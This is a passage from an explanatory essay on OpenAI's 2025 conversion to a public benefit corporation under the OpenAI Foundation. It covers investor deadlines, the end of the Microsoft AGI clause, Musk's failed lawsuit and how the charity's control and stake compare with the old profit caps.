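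By 2026 much of the discussion had returned to Altman himself. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz treated the dismissal, which they called "the blip", as key to understanding him and the problems with his leadership. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Naughton had given his readers similar advice in his first piece. The directors of 2023 had studied Altman's character closely, and later testimony supported much of what they concluded, but they could not stop him from returning to the job within a week.

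## OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure

By the spring of 2025 Naughton was calling OpenAI "that curious profit-making nonprofit oxymoron run by Sam Altman". The company had already spent months trying to end this hybrid structure by removing the charity's control.

In his Observer column of 24 April 2025, Naughton disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought OpenAI's newly released model o3 was AGI. Naughton had asked o3 lots of questions and found it quicker and a bit slicker than its rivals, but he thought it was AGI only under OpenAI's "ultra-narrow definition", the Charter's test of economically valuable work. In 2023 he had used "AGI" to mean superintelligent machines, so he was now reading OpenAI's wording more closely. He reprinted the column's opening in *Catching up…*, a newsletter for readers who wondered where his work had gone. The Observer's new website had accidentally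 left out his columns after the Guardian sold the paper to Tortoise Media.

A jury decided Musk's case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. In his blog posts of 22 to 29 May, on the page *Friday 29 May, 2026*, Naughton recommended an essay on Musk as a new Henry Ford and called the gap between corporate valuations and reality "insane", but he did not mention OpenAI or Altman. His column of 26 June, *What links AI and JMW Turner?* (2026), compares AI to the steam train emerging from the mist in Turner's painting *Rain, Steam, and Speed*. Turner's viewers could at least see the engine, he wrote, whereas AI systems are black boxes by nature, a concern about the technology rather than who owns it. Naughton does not judge the restructuring in any of these passages, so his 2023 argument is the one to test against it.

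### Investors set a deadline

In March 2024 the outside review of Altman's dismissal concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. That October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, which would become debt if the company did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. A round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, followed in 2025, and SoftBank could halve its commitment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Tens of billions of dollars depended on a restructuring, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

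None of these investors had a vote on the charity's board, but they did not need one because OpenAI had accepted terms that made keeping the old structure very expensive. It accepted those terms before any regulator had approved a new structure.

OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity would give up control, receive shares in return, and spend its money on causes such as health, education and science.

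OpenAI justified the move by the cost of developing AGI. Ingram, in *Elon Musk makes a good point*, quoted the company's account of a calculation from early 2017, when its leaders realised that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. By 2024 OpenAI was also saying that investors on this scale wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual corporate structure. This fairly describes what investors wanted, but it doesn't explain why the charity had to give up control as well as the profit caps.

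### The objections, and the retreat of May 2025

*Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. Both officials police charities, so as long as the charity was in charge, they could go to court if its directors abandoned the mission. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders, who have the least reason to sue, can bring a case over the public purpose.

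Former employees also felt misled. Twelve of them told the court in Musk's case that OpenAI had used the charity's control to recruit staff. In *Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit*, Marcus pointed to a 2017 video in which Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don’t ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities* (2026), Catherine Bracy, who runs a nonprofit concerned with social mobility, recalled Altman telling her in 2022 that he would never let OpenAI go corporate, which she more or less believed.

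On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of the plan. The charity would keep control of the new public benefit corporation, but OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees, quoted in *OpenAI non-profit and public benefit* (manton, 2025), Altman put the company's needs at hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. He also wrote that OpenAI wanted the charity to be "the largest and most effective nonprofit in history".

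The plan did not reassure the critics. Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?* noted that the company had not precisely defined "control", and quoted a former employee, Page Hedley, as saying that the change did "not seem at all like a victory". Fortune (2025) thought that the plan hid the conflict between profit and mission, "leaving it to fester until the next crisis". Another journalist, Clarke (2025), covered the news for the Observer on 11 May in *OpenAI rows back on plan to become 'for profit' company*. Anish Tondwalkar, also a former employee, told her that the devil was in the details "and currently we don’t have any".

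### What the attorneys general accepted

The details came out on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed the restructuring. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* called it a feat of legal engineering that had taken lawyers, bankers and the two attorneys general 18 months to negotiate.

The charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. These percentages are from the day of the restructuring, and each later sale of new shares dilutes them.

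The Foundation holds only a quarter of the shares but controls the company through special voting rights. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. These concessions go well beyond the December 2024 plan, under which the charity would have been a rich shareholder with no control.

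The weak point is that most of the people who exercise the Foundation's powers over the company also run the company. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI committed to having at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board within a year. Even then, most Foundation directors would sit on both boards.

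The restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Altman said that day that a stock market listing was the most likely path, given how much capital the company would need. The New York Times put OpenAI's value at $730 billion in May 2026.

### Whether the charity got a fair price

OpenAI's defenders can point to the OpenAI Foundation's endowment, which is larger than the Gates Foundation's. The OpenAI Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against risks from AI. *There's a bigger story in the OpenAI for-profit news* (2025), a Vox article, suggested that the restructuring might entirely change how people approach those risks, especially biological ones.

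In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi described how the charity had lost its right, under the old rules, to everything above the investors' caps. He quoted Brockman's prediction that a successful OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", most of which would have gone to the charity. Zvi doubted that the warrant would ever be honoured, and OpenAI had not published the formula for how many shares it would bring.

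A simplified example shows why the two sides can judge the deal so differently. It assumes the old caps added up to $500 billion and leaves out the warrant and any other claims on the money. If OpenAI produced $400 billion for its owners, the charity would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would bring it $104 billion. If OpenAI produced $3 trillion, the charity would have received $2.5 trillion under the caps and would now get $780 billion. The break-even point is about $676 billion, so the new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse if it does what its founders said it would do. The caps were meant to deal with enormous success, so it is hard to call the exchange fair on OpenAI's own forecasts.

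OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. It had earlier promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the newer version says only that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In an article published by Tufts University's Fletcher School, a scholar of nonprofit accountability called the loss of the word "safely" a significant and largely unreported shift. The new wording on the tax form does not change the directors' legal duties, and it matches the mission OpenAI had long stated elsewhere. The removal of the words about financial return matters at least as much to Naughton's argument.

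### The end of the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract on the day of the restructuring. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, so the board no longer had the final say. A declaration would also have much less effect, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems developed after AGI. The panel's confirmation would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft.

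That arrangement lasted six months. The two companies announced new terms on 27 April 2026, the day jury selection began in Musk's case. *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury* (Nusca, 2026) covered the jury selection the next morning. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology achieves. This change led Willison to call the AGI clause "now-deceased".

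OpenAI's leaders can still announce AGI whenever they like, but Microsoft's rights no longer depend on it. This removes a bad incentive, since both companies had financial reasons to argue about what counted as AGI. It also removes the only contract term that would have denied OpenAI's largest investor access to its most powerful systems.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in the summer of 2024. According to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026), he claimed that OpenAI's leaders had duped him into donating $38 million and worked with Microsoft to "steal a charity". Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* reports that for nearly two years he demanded that OpenAI pay him $134 billion, his expert's estimate of what his early contributions had become worth. Three weeks before the trial, he told the court that the money should go to the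 charity instead. He also wanted the judge to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman.

Musk was an awkward opponent of the move. He had founded a competing for-profit company, xAI, in 2023, and The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Gruber, noted that he appeared to have insisted that OpenAI could not keep up as a nonprofit. It added that outside legal experts thought he was unlikely to win much of what he asked for. Marcus trusted neither side but thought Musk had a point about OpenAI's broken promises.

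The jury never reached that point because it found that Musk had sued too late, after the three-year legal limit. It ruled unanimously for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation. Daring Fireball's *Jury Rejects Elon Musk’s Claim Against Sam Altman in Unanimous Verdict* (2026) quoted the New York Times's explanation that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of as far back as 2021. The verdict was, as a lawyer quoted by The Overspill (2026) put it, "a massive win for Altman", since the restructuring survived and he kept his job. Musk promised to appeal, according to Platformer's *Following*.

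The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, without deciding whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose or whether Microsoft had helped them. Their finding about what Musk knew in 2021 also does not settle whether the charity received enough in the deal that OpenAI completed in 2025. The attorneys general examined that deal, negotiated conditions and let it go ahead, but no court tested its terms at trial.

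### What became of the conflicts Naughton described

OpenAI and Microsoft resolved their conflict over AGI in Microsoft's favour, first by extending Microsoft's rights past the arrival of AGI and then by dropping the test for it. Microsoft is still a large investor that cannot choose the directors, and it gave up its observer seat on the board in July 2024. But it now holds ordinary shares with no cap on their value.

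The conflict between the mission and investors' returns remains, in a milder legal form. Directors of the old group had to put the mission first in everything, while those of the new company may balance it against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Much will therefore depend on what counts as a safety question. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon clearly counts. Whether to release a chatbot a few months early because a competitor is about to launch one is much less clear, and the directors have a commercial reason to treat that decision as ordinary business.

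OpenAI has also moved part of the conflict into the charity. Under the caps, a small rise in the company's value made little difference to the charity. The Foundation now owns shares whose value can rise or fall by billions of dollars, and which fund its work on health and AI safety. If its safety committee stops an important release, the Foundation could lose more money than most charities ever have. Kolter's committee may well be willing to do that, but in 2023 the charity could consider such a decision without having a $130 billion shareholding of its own at stake.
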